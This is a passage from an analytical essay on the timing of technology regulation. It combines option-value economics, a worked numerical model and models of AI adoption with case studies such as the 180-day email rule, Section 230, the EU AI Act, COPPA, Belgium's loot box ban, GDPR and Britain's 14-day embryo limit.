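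Events soon supported part of Brin and Page's warning about advertising on search engines. In 2002, after a complaint that search engines were passing off paid listings as ordinary results, FTC staff told the industry to label them more clearly. Yet in an experiment by Sahni and Zhang, people used a search engine more when its advertisements were more prominent. Brin and Page had correctly identified a pressure on search engine owners, but they could not tell from that whether advertising would leave users worse off overall.

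Brin and Page had an easier forecast to make than the telephone's promoters, who had to guess what millions of people would enjoy. They only had to work out who would pay for a search engine and what those customers would want in return. This second kind of forecast is probably more reliable, because a firm's need to please its paying customers changes less than the public's tastes. But two famous cases cannot prove it. A fair test would collect many forecasts of both kinds, made before the outcomes were known, and count how many came true.

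A forecast based on who pays also fails if the forecaster is wrong about who will pay. In 1922 Herbert Hoover, then the US commerce secretary, called it inconceivable that Americans would let radio be drowned in "advertising chatter". David Sarnoff, a manager at the Radio Corporation of America, expected the money to come from selling receivers. That August a New York station sold its first advertisement, and within about a decade advertising paid for most American broadcasting. Someone in early 1922 could have predicted how advertisers' money would affect programmes, but could not have been sure that advertisers would fund them.

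A legislator can sometimes act despite this uncertainty by passing a rule that affects a firm only if it chooses a particular way of making money. For example, a ban on using private messages to target advertising has very little effect on a messaging app that ends up charging a subscription. If the app turns to advertising instead, the ban is already in place before the firm has built anything that depends on the messages.

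### Speculation and hype

In his 2007 article *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to a common way of arguing about future technology. People who argue this way start with a possibility, for example that brain implants might one day let people share their thoughts, then describe a problem that would follow and urge others to deal with it now. By the end, the audience is worrying about an imaginary product as though it were on its way. Nordmann thought this wasted scarce ethical attention on technologies that might never exist. The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that refusing to discuss speculative cases would leave scientists and policymakers without guidance on them.

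Nordmann's objection applies especially to legislatures, which pass few laws on technology and should not waste them on fantasies. It also reveals a weakness in long forecasts. A prediction that requires four independent things to happen, each with a 70 per cent chance, will come true only about one time in four. This is less of a problem for early rules when they deal with products already on sale. Predicting what a messaging app will do if it starts selling advertising requires far fewer assumptions than predicting what brain implants will do to friendship.

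The historian of technology Lee Vinsel made a different complaint in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on the industry's exaggerations. A company tells advertisers that it can predict and steer people's behaviour, and critics repeat the claim as a warning instead of asking whether it is true. This can lead legislators to regulate a power the company does not have, while giving the company free publicity.

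Many rules do not depend on companies' claims about how well their products work. If a company reads a person's private messages to choose advertisements, that person has lost some privacy even if the advertisements sell nothing. Legislators can check for criti-hype, which is criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims, by supposing that a product works half as well as its maker says. The case for protecting private messages would still hold, but the case for a rule based on an app's supposed power to change people's votes might not.

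Firms can also respond to a rule in ways regulators did not foresee. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that the harms of AI arise from interactions among firms, users and regulators, so nobody can list them all in advance, and that rules often move harm elsewhere instead of removing it. Paz offers no data, but the argument fits what happened when Apple restricted its advertising identifier and companies looked for substitutes. This gives regulators a reason to be modest about what any rule will achieve, but it does not favour late rules, because firms will adapt to those too and may by then have more money and experience to do so.

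The fourth premise therefore holds best for knowledge of firms' incentives. Regulators can often foresee what a monetisation model will give a firm an incentive to do, but they will rarely know how much harm will follow or what new uses people will discover. Economists have studied when it is better to postpone a decision under this kind of uncertainty.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a firm can build a factory for 100 but cannot resell it. In a year, the firm will learn whether the factory is worth 150 or 70, which are equally likely. Building today brings an average gain of 10. Waiting a year and building only if the factory is worth 150 brings an average gain of 25, ignoring interest and lost sales. The difference of 15 is the option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

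Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied this idea to nature. A government can develop a wild valley later, but it cannot restore one it has already developed. If people are likely to learn more about what the wild valley is worth, the government has a reason to restrict development for now, even if it does not mind taking risks. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later developed a theory of option value for business investment. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that their theory is mathematically the same as Arrow and Fisher's. He also explains that ordinary cost-benefit analysis misses the option value because it replaces uncertain future benefits with their average, as though nobody would learn anything before the next decision.

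The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes that waiting has an option value only if it allows regulators to gather new information. A regulator who postpones a decision for five years and learns nothing new has gained nothing from the delay.

Option value can be a reason to regulate now or a reason to wait. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two kinds of irreversibility in environmental policy that work in opposite directions. A power company that has installed equipment to clean its smoke cannot get the money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless, so the government has a reason to wait. But the smoke may also do permanent damage to lakes and forests, which is a reason to act now.

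The case for waiting can be strong. In Pindyck's simplest model, the harm done by each unit of pollution rises and falls unpredictably, and the government can pay a fixed, unrecoverable cost to stop further emissions. If the harm has no overall trend but varies by about 20 per cent a year, and the interest rate is 4 per cent, the government should wait until the harm is twice what ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require.

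This doubling applies only if none of the policy's cost can be recovered. An early rule on a digital product may cost much less to reverse, because a firm that has not yet built an advertising system can still build one if the government repeals the rule. Waiting for better information makes a mistaken rule less likely, but it can also make one more expensive, because firms keep investing in the meantime.

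There is no general answer to which irreversibility matters more. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports that, for climate change, the permanence of emissions usually outweighs the value of waiting under realistic figures. Climate researchers can draw on decades of measurements, which a regulator of a new app does not have.

### A worked example

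Suppose a new practice brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 30 per cent chance that it also causes harm of 40 in each period. The expected harm is 12 a period, so on average the practice loses 2 a period. A regulator who had to decide once and for all would forbid it, but this one can change the decision after the first period.

If the regulator allows the practice, the first period brings an average loss of 2, and everyone then knows whether the practice is harmful. There is a 70 per cent chance that it is harmless and continues, which adds 7 on average. If it is harmful, the regulator ends it at a loss of K, which includes wasted investment, legal battles and disruption to users. K can be no higher than 30, because above that it would be less damaging to tolerate the practice for one more period. Allowing the practice is therefore worth −2 + 7 − 0.3K, or 5 − 0.3K.

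If the regulator restricts the practice, nothing happens in the first period. The regulator may still learn, with probability q, whether the practice is harmful, for example from laboratory research or from a country that allowed it. If the practice proves harmless, the regulator lifts the restriction and society gains 10. If the regulator learns nothing, the restriction stays, because the expected harm still outweighs the expected gain. Restricting is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 × q, or 7q.

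| Chance of learning the truth under a restriction (q) | Value of restricting | Allowing is better if K is below | The same limit if half of mistaken restrictions are never lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 10.8 |
| 1 | 7 | never better | 5 |

If the regulator can learn the truth only from use, allowing the practice is better unless ending it would be quite expensive. If the regulator is sure to learn the truth anyway, restricting is always better, because allowing the practice is worth only 5 even when ending it costs nothing.

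The last column covers a less obvious danger, that a restriction outlives its purpose because legislators are busy or because some firms profit from it, as taxi owners did from limits on the number of taxis. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a mistaken restriction is never lifted, the value of restricting falls by half, from 7q to 3.5q. Allowing the practice can then be better even when q is 1, provided K is below 5. The case for an early rule therefore depends on how hard it would be to lift a mistaken rule, as well as on how hard it is to end harmful practices. Legislators can make a rule easier to lift, for example by giving it an expiry date.

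The result depends heavily on the chance of harm. Whatever the values of K and q, allowing the practice is better if that chance is 10 per cent instead of 30, and restricting it is better if the chance is 50 per cent. The rest of the calculation is of little use to a regulator who cannot tell a 10 per cent risk from a 50 per cent risk.

Regulators can also allow a practice on a small scale. Suppose a trial with a tenth of the users is enough to reveal whether the practice is harmful, and costs a tenth as much to end. The average loss in the first period is then 0.2, and the trial is worth 6.8 − 0.03K. Even if K is 30, the trial is worth 5.9, which is more than full release is worth at any value of K. It is also better than restricting unless q is above about 0.84. But the advantage disappears if the harm becomes visible only when nearly everyone uses the product.

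### Why economists' models give different advice

Economists have recently built more elaborate models of this choice, mostly with AI in mind. The models address how fast a technology should spread, not how its makers should earn money, but their results depend on the same issues of learning and reversibility.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) recommend adopting such technologies slowly. They imagine an economy in which each industry can replace an old technology with a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster", and some industries would then be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might discover that chatbots harm learning but be unable to remove them from classrooms.

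People in this model learn by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it a little less likely that one is coming. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 per cent after 40. Industries should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do the least damage. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years.

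If the technology improves faster, full adoption should take even longer, almost 60 years, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it. A short delay also matters less, compared with avoiding a disaster, when the technology has a great future. The result applies only if the potential damage is large. When the damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

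The 40-year figure should not guide policy, and Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions. In their example, the old and new technologies start out equally productive, and the new one's productivity grows only 0.6 percentage points a year faster. After ten years it is about 6 per cent better, so industries lose little by waiting. A product that is very useful from the first day would give them a much stronger reason to adopt it quickly.

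*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes the assumption about learning and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, people discover harm only by using the technology, and are more likely to notice it when there are more users. If adoption is easy to reverse, rapid release can be worthwhile even when the first period is likely to bring a loss. With the benefit of 10 and harm of 40 from the worked example, and no cost of ending the practice, full release is better if the chance of harm is below 40 per cent. Without learning, the limit would be 25 per cent.

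When adoption is irreversible, Gans finds that learning makes optimists more cautious but may persuade pessimists to try a limited release. A small difference in the chance of harm can change the right decision. If the sizes of the benefit and harm stay the same, a 26 per cent chance of harm would justify first releasing the product to just under half of its potential users, but a 30 per cent chance would not justify releasing it to anyone.

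In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans advises running more small-scale experiments while any damage is still limited, instead of pausing development. This advice is somewhat at odds with his model, in which small trials reveal little. If the chance of harm is 30 per cent, no result from a trial with fewer than 22 per cent of users could justify wider release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles are more optimistic about testing in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). As Gans describes their model, developers can test a system for harm without widespread adoption, so they can expose very few people.

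How much a trial can reveal depends on the harm. A careful experiment with a few hundred people might show that an app disturbs their sleep, but it would probably miss the pressure from friends that kept students on TikTok. Gans similarly argues that laboratory tests can miss what happens when a new social media algorithm changes the behaviour of a whole population.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use with learning from the passage of time. It recommends an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far a technology can spread in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. A regulator could, for example, let a firm show a new kind of advertising to 5 per cent of users in the first year and raise the limit if no serious problem appears.

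The cap works even if the firm knows more than the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume the firm is more willing to take risks than society, because it keeps more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. If such a firm chooses to grow more slowly than the cap allows, it has probably seen a warning that should worry everyone else even more. The regulator can therefore leave it alone below the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best worst-case result. It is also the only such policy that a regulator would have no reason to abandon partway through.

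Their proof does not establish where a real cap should be. They write that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 now seems premature, because people have since learned a lot from more powerful systems, which have not caused significant harm. They also assume that nobody can scale a technology back once it has spread, which makes caution more valuable than it would be for a practice that firms could easily drop.

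Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, asks whether the regulator will still have the power to act after learning a technology's effects. He agrees with Gans that people mostly learn about a technology by using it. But the growth that produces this knowledge also gives the industry money, employees and sympathetic customers, which it can use to block regulation. His example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US election cycle.

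In the worked example, this means K rises while the regulator is learning. Suppose K is 4 when the practice begins and q is 0.5. Allowing the practice looks slightly better than restricting it, by 3.8 to 3.5. But if K has reached 20 by the time the effects are known, allowing it was worth −1. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, warns that a decision made in stages is not a real option unless the decision-maker has a credible right to act later. The same applies to a government that plans to wait for evidence but cannot act on what it learns.

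Callander suggests giving authority to an independent agency before the industry becomes powerful, rather than restricting the technology at once. He also suggests keeping the industry's richest firms separate from those with many employees and a popular message. These measures would slow the rise of K while people continued to learn. But his argument rests on reasoning and a few examples, and the strength of the effect must vary. Uber's experience in New York fits the argument well, but Meta eventually changed its advertising choices in Europe despite its size.

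| Work | How people learn about harm | Can they reverse adoption? | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting, however few people use the technology | Not in every industry | Adopt gradually, starting where the potential damage is smallest |
| Gans | Through use | Considers both cases | Move faster if adoption is reversible, and otherwise consider a limited release |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Through use and by waiting | No | Cap growth and adjust the cap as evidence arrives |
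| Callander | Mostly through use | Less easily as the industry gains power | Create a protected regulator early and limit the industry's political power |

Waiting can give people time to make a product safer, as well as time to learn about its harms. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the productivity of safety research as the main unknown in deciding how fast to develop AI. A pause is worth more if this research is productive. For a digital product, a delay might similarly give engineers time to design advertising that does not need personal data. If nobody does this work, the delay is useful only for what people learn during it.

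Governments may also be able to avoid choosing between permission and restriction. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that making firms pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. Regulators then don't need to predict the harm, but the approach works only if victims can identify it, trace it to a firm and persuade a court to award damages. People whose browsing DoubleClick had tracked failed to persuade a court.

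The case for regulating a digital product early depends heavily on whether its harm is visible in the design or only in use. Engineers could see the danger of third-party cookies in the design, and tracking later proved very hard to end. In the worked example's terms, q and K were both high, which is when the case for an early rule is strongest.

The social pressure that keeps people on a platform is a harder case, because a regulator may be unable to detect it until the platform is popular, and by then it may be hard to break. When q is low and K is high, outright restriction and free release can both be serious mistakes. Limiting how fast the product spreads would at least give researchers time to look for this pressure while there are still non-users to compare with users.

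## What early rules have done

In the worked example, a mistaken early rule did harm only by forbidding something useful. Past rules have gone wrong in at least four ways, and critics of early regulation often blame all four on timing. A premature rule fits the product that existed when legislators wrote it, but the product then changes. A misdirected rule governs the wrong feature. An unenforced rule may be sensible, but nobody makes firms obey it. A rule that protects incumbents costs newcomers so much to follow that established firms benefit.

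| Failure | How it could happen to a messaging app | Would waiting have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Premature | A law covers text, and users switch to voice messages | Yes, if the app had settled by then |
| Misdirected | A law makes the app ask for consent, and users click "yes" without reading | Only if legislators learned in the meantime what to regulate |
| Unenforced | A law bans advertising based on messages, but the regulator has no staff to check | No |
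| Protects incumbents | A law requires an audit that only the largest apps can afford | Probably not, since large firms would have more influence over a later law |

An early rule can fail because it came too soon, but it can also fail because it regulates the wrong feature or because there are too few inspectors to enforce it. Those last two problems can still occur if the regulator waits ten years.

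Opponents of early rules cite Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles an hour and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote the law for steam traction engines, but low speed limits held back cars until 1896. Supporters of caution cite thalidomide, a drug that American regulators kept off the market in 1960 and 1961 while it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere.

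These cases are a biased sample. People remember rules that look absurd or that prevented a visible disaster, forget those that legislators quietly repaired, and never see the useful products or harmful practices that a rule stopped from appearing. Famous cases can therefore show how early rules fail, but not how often they fail. A fair count would follow every rule that a group of legislatures adopted for new products in, say, the 1990s.

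### Email and the 180-day line

When the US Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act in 1986, the web did not exist. Most email users were businesses and enthusiasts who dialled into services such as CompuServe. Storage was expensive, so a service usually held a message only until the recipient downloaded it. The Supreme Court had ruled in the 1970s that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for many records they hand to a bank or phone company, and nobody knew whether this applied to email.

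The act required police to get a warrant to read stored messages up to 180 days old. For older messages they could use a subpoena, which needs no judge's approval, though they generally had to notify the user, sometimes after a delay. Legislators saw a message left on a company's computer for six months as abandoned, or as similar to a business record in a warehouse.

Then storage became cheap. Google launched Gmail in 2004 with a free gigabyte for each user and encouraged people to keep everything. An old email now had less legal protection than a letter in a desk drawer. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires the government to get a warrant to read email, however old it is. The ruling applied in only four states, but the large email companies soon demanded warrants everywhere. In 2013 a Justice Department official told Congress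 that there was no principled basis for the 180-day line. The House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to remove it and passed the bill again in 2017, but the Senate did not act either time.

The 180-day line is the clearest example of a premature rule. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) warns that detailed rules for new technologies risk "freezing early assumptions into law", and the 180-day line did this with an assumption about the price of storage.

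Defenders of the act can reply that it protected newer messages 24 years before the court did. If Congress had not passed it, police might have read those messages without a warrant too. The act also limited when companies could pass messages on to other people. Congress could have acted just as early and kept these benefits by requiring a warrant for every message. That would have avoided the act's mistake, which was to rely on an unnecessary forecast of how long people would keep their email.

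### Section 230

An early rule can also protect an industry from liability. In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for an anonymous post that accused a brokerage firm of fraud. CompuServe had escaped liability in a similar case four years earlier because it did not review what people posted, whereas Prodigy moderated its forums. Trying to remove abuse therefore increased a service's risk of liability.

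Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act became law in February 1996, when about 40 million people used the internet. It prevented courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users wrote, and protected services that removed material in good faith. It left federal criminal law and intellectual property law in force. In 1997 an appeals court read the protection broadly and ruled that America Online was not liable for false posts about a man even though he had told the company about them.

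Section 230 dates from the same period as the Clinton administration's policy of leaving online commerce to the private sector. Carvão and colleagues recount that advocates of light regulation credit the policies of the 1990s with creating the modern internet economy. Advocates of precaution link Section 230's legal protection, and the lack of rules for social media, to damage to mental health and democracy.

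Congress wrote the 1996 law with forums in mind, and it came to cover companies whose software chooses which of millions of videos to show a teenager next. That makes the law look premature. But it also protects small forums, review sites and Wikipedia, which still work much as Congress imagined and could not afford to defend a lawsuit over every post.

European law protects companies that host users' posts less broadly than Section 230 does. Under a directive from 2000, a host can lose its protection if it knows that something is illegal and does not remove it promptly. American social networks still grew very large in Europe, so they did not need such broad protection everywhere. But Europeans worry about many of the same harms, which makes it hard to blame those harms mainly on Section 230. The comparison is weak evidence for both points, because the companies first grew under American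 law before they expanded abroad.

Section 230 also suggests that when legislatures wait, courts may make the rules instead. If Congress had done nothing in 1996, courts would have continued to make rules for online services, perhaps by following the Prodigy decision.

### A law that changed while legislators wrote it

The European Union's AI Act shows that a product can change before the law governing it is finished. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI by use, with strict duties for a system that screened job applicants but not for a spam filter. This approach did not suit general-purpose models, which can do both tasks and thousands of others.

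OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, say that its popularity surprised EU legislators. According to an account in ThePrint, a small group of politicians then worked out a new draft in 11 days, about six months after the launch. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted rules for the models themselves. That autumn, governments including those of France, Germany, Italy and Spain challenged Parliament's overall position, and rules for general-purpose AI were one of the most disputed subjects. Negotiators reached a compromise in December after a 36-hour session.

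The final version of the EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, requires the makers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from attack. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

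Risto Uuk disputes critics' view that this history proves legislators cannot keep up with technology. He helped shape the rules on general-purpose models at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. Uuk (2026) argues in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that ChatGPT only made a known problem impossible to ignore. He points out that the institute and others had told the Commission about the gap in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. EU governments had also agreed on some duties for general-purpose systems by late 2022.

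The early warnings did not immediately lead to a remedy. Uuk describes a proposal from Slovenia, which chaired the negotiations between governments in November 2021, as the first sign that general-purpose AI models might need separate treatment. But Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) shows that the draft singled them out mainly to exempt them, unless someone combined them with a high-risk use.

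The EU was also lucky to be slow. If it had passed the original proposal within a year, the new law would have had no rules for the most important AI products. More than three years of negotiation gave it time to add them. This is an argument for waiting, though legislators could not have known in 2021 that the delay would be useful.

The strict duties for high-risk uses ran into a different problem, late technical standards. Companies were supposed to comply by following these detailed standards, which the Commission requested in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide that Parliament updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first standard in October 2026.

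By then the EU had changed the law. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products that other EU laws already cover, such as machinery, from August 2027 to August 2028. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the official reasons, which include late standards, delays in setting up national authorities and a heavier burden on companies than legislators had expected. The Commission had wanted the duties to begin only after it confirmed that the standards were ready, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, but Parliament and the governments insisted on fixed dates.

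Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", because they gave the EU more time without fixing what she considers excessive demands on high-risk systems. But as well as relaxing the law, the EU added bans on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, also cover systems that people can easily misuse this way if their makers have not taken reasonable precautions.

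Because of the delay, nobody yet knows how well the high-risk rules work. The episode supports a narrower criticism of early rules, which is that legislators set deadlines for duties that companies could not easily carry out because the standards did not exist. They could have made the same mistake with a mature technology.

### Children's privacy and the age of 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 addressed a problem that regulators had already measured. The FTC checked 212 children's websites that year and found that 89 per cent collected personal information, while fewer than 10 per cent gave parents any control over it. The law required sites to get a parent's consent if they were aimed at children or actually knew a user was under 13. Edward Markey, one of the law's sponsors, had wanted a higher age limit, but internet companies and some civil liberties groups objected.

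Bernstein used this law as evidence that early rules work, because children's sites began to collect less information. The first surveys could not capture how social networks later reacted. Asking parents for consent was expensive, so Facebook and others banned children under 13 and asked new users for their date of birth, which a child could lie about to get in. For *Why parents help their children lie to Facebook about age* (2011), boyd, Hargittai and colleagues surveyed 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14. Among parents of 12-year-olds, 55 per cent said their child had a Facebook account, and about three-quarters of those parents had helped to create it.

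Supporters of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act can fairly say that it protected children on sites that acknowledged serving them. It also gave the FTC a basis for later action, including a $170 million settlement with Google and YouTube in 2019 over data collected from viewers of children's videos. Critics can say that it gave general websites a reason not to find out how old their users were and led families to lie about their children's ages.

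Part of the problem is that the law relies on consent. The Knight Institute's *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law* argues that individual consent cannot control a large data business. A user who accepts or refuses a list of options has no say over companies' arrangements to share data, and a company may be able to infer information that the user refused to give. The essay is about newer American privacy bills, but its argument also applies to parental consent. A mother can decide whether an app may collect her son's name, but she has little power over the advertising system behind the app.

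The law also dealt with data, and it was written before anyone had built an endless feed of videos. It does little about features that keep children using an app longer than they want to. That does not make it a bad privacy law, but people now expect it to solve a problem it was never meant for. Waiting might have produced a better law, though the Knight Institute found that American legislators were still relying on consent more than twenty years later.

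### Belgium's ban on loot boxes

Belgium had trouble enforcing its rules on loot boxes, which are packages in video games that give players a random reward. Many games sell them for real money. They caused an international controversy in 2017, after Electronic Arts included loot boxes that gave players an advantage in *Star Wars Battlefront II*.

The Belgian Gaming Commission, which regulates gambling, investigated four games, including *Overwatch* and *FIFA 18*. In April 2018, *Research Report on Loot Boxes* (Naessens, 2018) explained that Belgian law counts a game as gambling if players stake something and can win or lose, and if chance plays at least some part. The commission concluded that paid loot boxes met this test and that companies offering them without a gambling licence could face prosecution. In the industry's response, *Report by the Belgian Gaming Commission on loot boxes*,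 Video Games Europe stressed that every platform already let parents control their children's spending.

Several large companies obeyed Belgium's ban. Electronic Arts, for example, stopped selling the currency for *FIFA*'s player packs there in January 2019. But in 2022 the legal scholar Leon Xiao checked the 100 highest-earning iPhone games in Belgium, and his paper *Breaking Ban* reports that 82 per cent still sold random rewards, as did 80.2 per cent of those rated suitable for children aged 12 and over. Some companies had tried to block Belgian players, but Xiao easily got around the blocks.

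In *What did players think about Belgium's 'ban' on loot boxes?*, Xiao and Denoo (2023) attribute the lack of enforcement partly to a shortage of money. A single app store could contain more than a million games, too many for a small regulator to check. Xiao argues that an unenforced ban can be worse than none, because it gives parents false confidence and companies that ignore the law can take customers from those that withdraw their games.

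The psychologist Veli-Matti Karhulahti, who oversaw the study's open peer review, was less sure that the ban had failed. In *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their “ban”*, Karhulahti (2022) cited a Finnish law from 2003 that required cyclists to wear helmets but set no fine. Helmet use slowly rose from 35 to 60 per cent, though the law may not have been the cause. He also questioned whether some games in the study sold loot boxes, since players could get them only indirectly, for example by buying a pass and then earning rewards. One reviewer added that a game can rise in the rankings without gaining any players if a rival leaves.

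Publicity led some companies to change their games in Belgium when enforcement had not. Xiao's *The Belgian ‘ban’ on loot boxes did NOT work* (2023) lists companies, including Roblox, that did so within weeks of the first reports. In September 2022 the Gaming Commission suggested replacing the ban with conditions under which companies could sell loot boxes safely. It repeated in December 2024 that the general ban had "proved difficult to enforce", according to *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media*. In January 2025 an Antwerp court confirmed in a case against Apple that paid loot boxes were illegal.

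Belgium's action against loot boxes is not evidence against early rules, because the practice was already established. Loot boxes had been a common monetisation model for years by 2018, and the law Belgium applied to them dated from 1999 (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The case does show that acting early is of little use if the regulator then has to inspect a million products. It might have been easier to make Apple and Google keep the games out of their stores.

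### Who bears the cost

Rules can favour incumbents even when legislators intend the opposite. If compliance costs every firm $200,000 a year, a start-up with sales of $1 million spends a fifth of its revenue on compliance, while a company with sales of $1 billion spends 0.02%.

The best evidence of this effect comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They estimate that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Developers rarely know beforehand which apps will succeed, so fewer attempts probably meant fewer successes. The researchers' model suggests the long-run value of the app market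 to users fell by about a third.

That last figure excludes any benefit from better privacy, the law's purpose. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users. Because developers sell the same apps around the world, the researchers had no group of similar apps entirely unaffected by the GDPR for comparison.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examined which companies supplied more than 27,000 popular websites with services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15 per cent fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so a measure of market concentration rose by 17 per cent, mainly because Google and Facebook gained relative to the others. Most of the overall change had faded by the end of 2018, but the change among advertising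 suppliers lasted.

Supporters of the GDPR can call the 15 per cent fall a success because fewer companies received people's data, but opponents can point out that the companies with the most data lost the least business.

Neither study measures the cost of acting early. The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive, but it arrived more than twenty years after web tracking began. The apps that left the market had been built under looser rules, so an early rule would have caused fewer such losses. The fall in new apps is more relevant to early rules, because an expensive requirement can deter new firms at any time. It may do more damage in a young market, where almost every firm is small.

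Timing also affects who influences a rule. Carvão and colleagues summarise the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that regulation often serves the industry it regulates. The makers of a new product have had little time to gain such influence, but an older industry that fears the product may already have it, as taxi owners did when Uber arrived.

### Britain's limit on embryo research

People who support early rules often cite a British law on embryo research. After the birth of Louise Brown in 1978, scientists could study human embryos outside the body, and no British law regulated this research. In 1984 a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended allowing research for up to 14 days after fertilisation. Around then, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and an embryo can no longer split into twins.

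Parliament could easily have banned embryo research. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have done so, but the bill ran out of time. Scientists and patients campaigned for the research, and in 1990 the Commons supported it by 364 votes to 193. That year's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act adopted the 14-day limit and required every laboratory to get a licence from a new authority.

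Many other countries copied Britain's 14-day limit on growing human embryos for research. Supporters say it reassured the public and let scientists know exactly what they could do. For a quarter of a century it barely restricted research, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for that long. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Some scientists now want to study later stages, when many miscarriages and birth defects begin, and in 2024 Britain's regulator backed an extension to 28 days. Opponents of embryo research think the law was wrong to allow it at all, and see each proposed extension as a sign that people have got used to it.

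Britain's law was early and clear, and it survived a huge improvement in the technology. Germany also passed an embryo law in 1990, which gave scientists certainty but banned almost all embryo research. An early law can therefore give researchers a stable basis for their work, as Britain's did, but this depends on what the law allows. Britain also had only a few laboratories to inspect, whereas Belgium had a million games.

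### When laws become hard to change

The 180-day threshold remained in law for many years after the reason for it had gone, although almost nobody defended it on principle. Laws, like technologies, are path dependent. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson argues that politics may be even more path dependent than markets. A firm usually loses money if it makes a bad product, but a legislature with a bad law faces no such test. Politicians also often deliberately make their policies hard to undo, because they expect their opponents to win power one day.

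Courts add to the problem because judges follow earlier decisions. In *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway explains that the order in which cases happen to arrive can therefore shape the law for decades. In a 1997 decision about America Online, for instance, one of the first courts to interpret Section 230 read it broadly. Other courts followed that reading, and companies then built businesses that relied on it.

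People also copy old laws. Many social networks around the world now set their minimum age at 13, which began as an American compromise in 1998. The GDPR set the age at which children can consent to online data collection at 16 but let each country lower it to 13. The FTC can update many details of the American children's privacy law, and in 2013 it extended the rules to cookies that track children across websites. But only Congress can change the age, because it is written into the statute.

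Laws and monetisation models both become hard to change partly because they gain supporters who have invested in them, and because other people make plans that depend on them. But a company may change a monetisation model that stops making money, as the New York Times did, whereas legislators can lose nothing when a law stops serving its purpose. However, a legislature can change a law for everyone with one vote, while a website can give up tracking only for itself.

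How easily legislators correct a law also depends on what happens if they do nothing. The EU amended the AI Act within two years because companies and governments were not ready for an approaching deadline. The US Senate had no such deadline for email. It also had less reason to act once the large email companies started demanding warrants for old messages, because most users then already had the protection the bill would have given them.

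## Rules designed to be revised

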